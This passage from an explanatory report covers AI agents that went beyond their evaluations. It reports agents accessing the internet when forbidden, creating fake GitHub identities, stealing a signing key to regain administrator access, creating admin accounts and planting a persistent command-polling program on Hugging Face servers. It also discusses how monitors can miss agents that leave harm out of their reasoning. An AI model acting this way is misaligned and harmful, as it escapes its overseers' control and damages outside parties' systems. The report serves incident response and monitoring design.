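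Reading a model's reasoning can still help a monitor. The same monitor would have caught the research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. Its actions alone were not enough to expose it. Evaluators could run one monitor with the chain of thought and another without it, and investigate if either raises an alert, though this would produce more false alarms.

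Anthropic plans to make the offline monitor harder to mislead, and has added another monitor aimed at incidents like these. OpenAI ran a similar test with the reviewing model from Codex, its programming tool. In preliminary experiments, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought. It used them mainly on its employees' coding agents, but has extended them to training and evaluations of its most capable models. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour.

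OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If notification also takes the full 30 minutes, the agents have an hour before the pause, enough for about 163 to 320 actions at the rates above.

The rule's main advantage is that staff no longer need proof of danger to stop a run. On 27 June the responders knew the activity was real, so under this rule they should have paused it, provided the alert was serious enough to page them. The rule would not have covered the team that saw forbidden internet access in May, because no monitor had paged anyone. OpenAI is writing a separate procedure for passing on what employees notice and deciding who has the authority to stop a run.

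OpenAI was still developing some of its tools when it published its report. One will let responders stop evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. Another will end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond soon. This is safer than WannaCry's design, in which a copy carried on if it received no answer. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys, such as fake passwords, that no legitimate task should touch.

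False alarms could undermine the rule. Suppose that an evaluator runs 10,000 agents that take 1,000 actions each, and that a monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000:

10,000 × 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 false alarms

Checking 1,000 alerts at half an hour each would take staff 500 hours, and they would soon be tempted to dismiss alerts without looking closely. Anthropic has seen something like this in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed exercises as false positives. A monitor with a narrow job, such as detecting unexpected internet access, should raise fewer false alarms than one that looks for hacking in a hacking test.

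AISI also intends its new monitoring to flag or block out-of-scope actions while an evaluation is running. AISI thinks this could have caught its July incident sooner. That seems likely, because creating fake identities on GitHub is easier to recognise from an agent's actions than from the volume of data leaving a machine.

### What remains after a run ends

The 19 July attack shows why ending a run is not enough. Agents regained administrator access with a signing key that earlier agents had stolen six days before. The key and code for using it had remained in a part of the package proxy's storage that any agent could read without logging in.

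OpenAI had not replaced the key because it had not yet discovered the theft. An evaluator who ends a run early but doesn't check what the agent took can likewise fail to replace a stolen key.

Agents can leave a lot to clean up. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board and shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. They also blocked ExploitGym from launching again, because stopping the current runs would not have prevented new ones. OpenAI then began rebuilding the affected cluster from scratch.

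Shutting down the research model itself took longer. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that every workload using that family of models had stopped, and it locked away the model files. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still in use and shut that down too. A company that wants to stop a model quickly needs an accurate list of where every version is running.

After a run is stopped, some of what it leaves behind may be on other people's systems. The agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Cutting the agents off from their model would not have removed it, and another agent could have sent it further commands. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, work out which credentials had been stolen, and replace them. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that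 a more thorough reconstruction recovered.

Evaluators also can't delete an account on GitHub or a package on PyPI with their own shutdown tools. They need help from whoever runs the service, as AISI needed GitHub's, and should know before a test begins whom to contact.

Deleting everything immediately would destroy evidence. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the application the agents had taken over on Modal and used them to reconstruct the attack. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents partly through files it had preserved from an outside storage account. Responders should cancel exposed credentials immediately but copy files and logs before deleting them.
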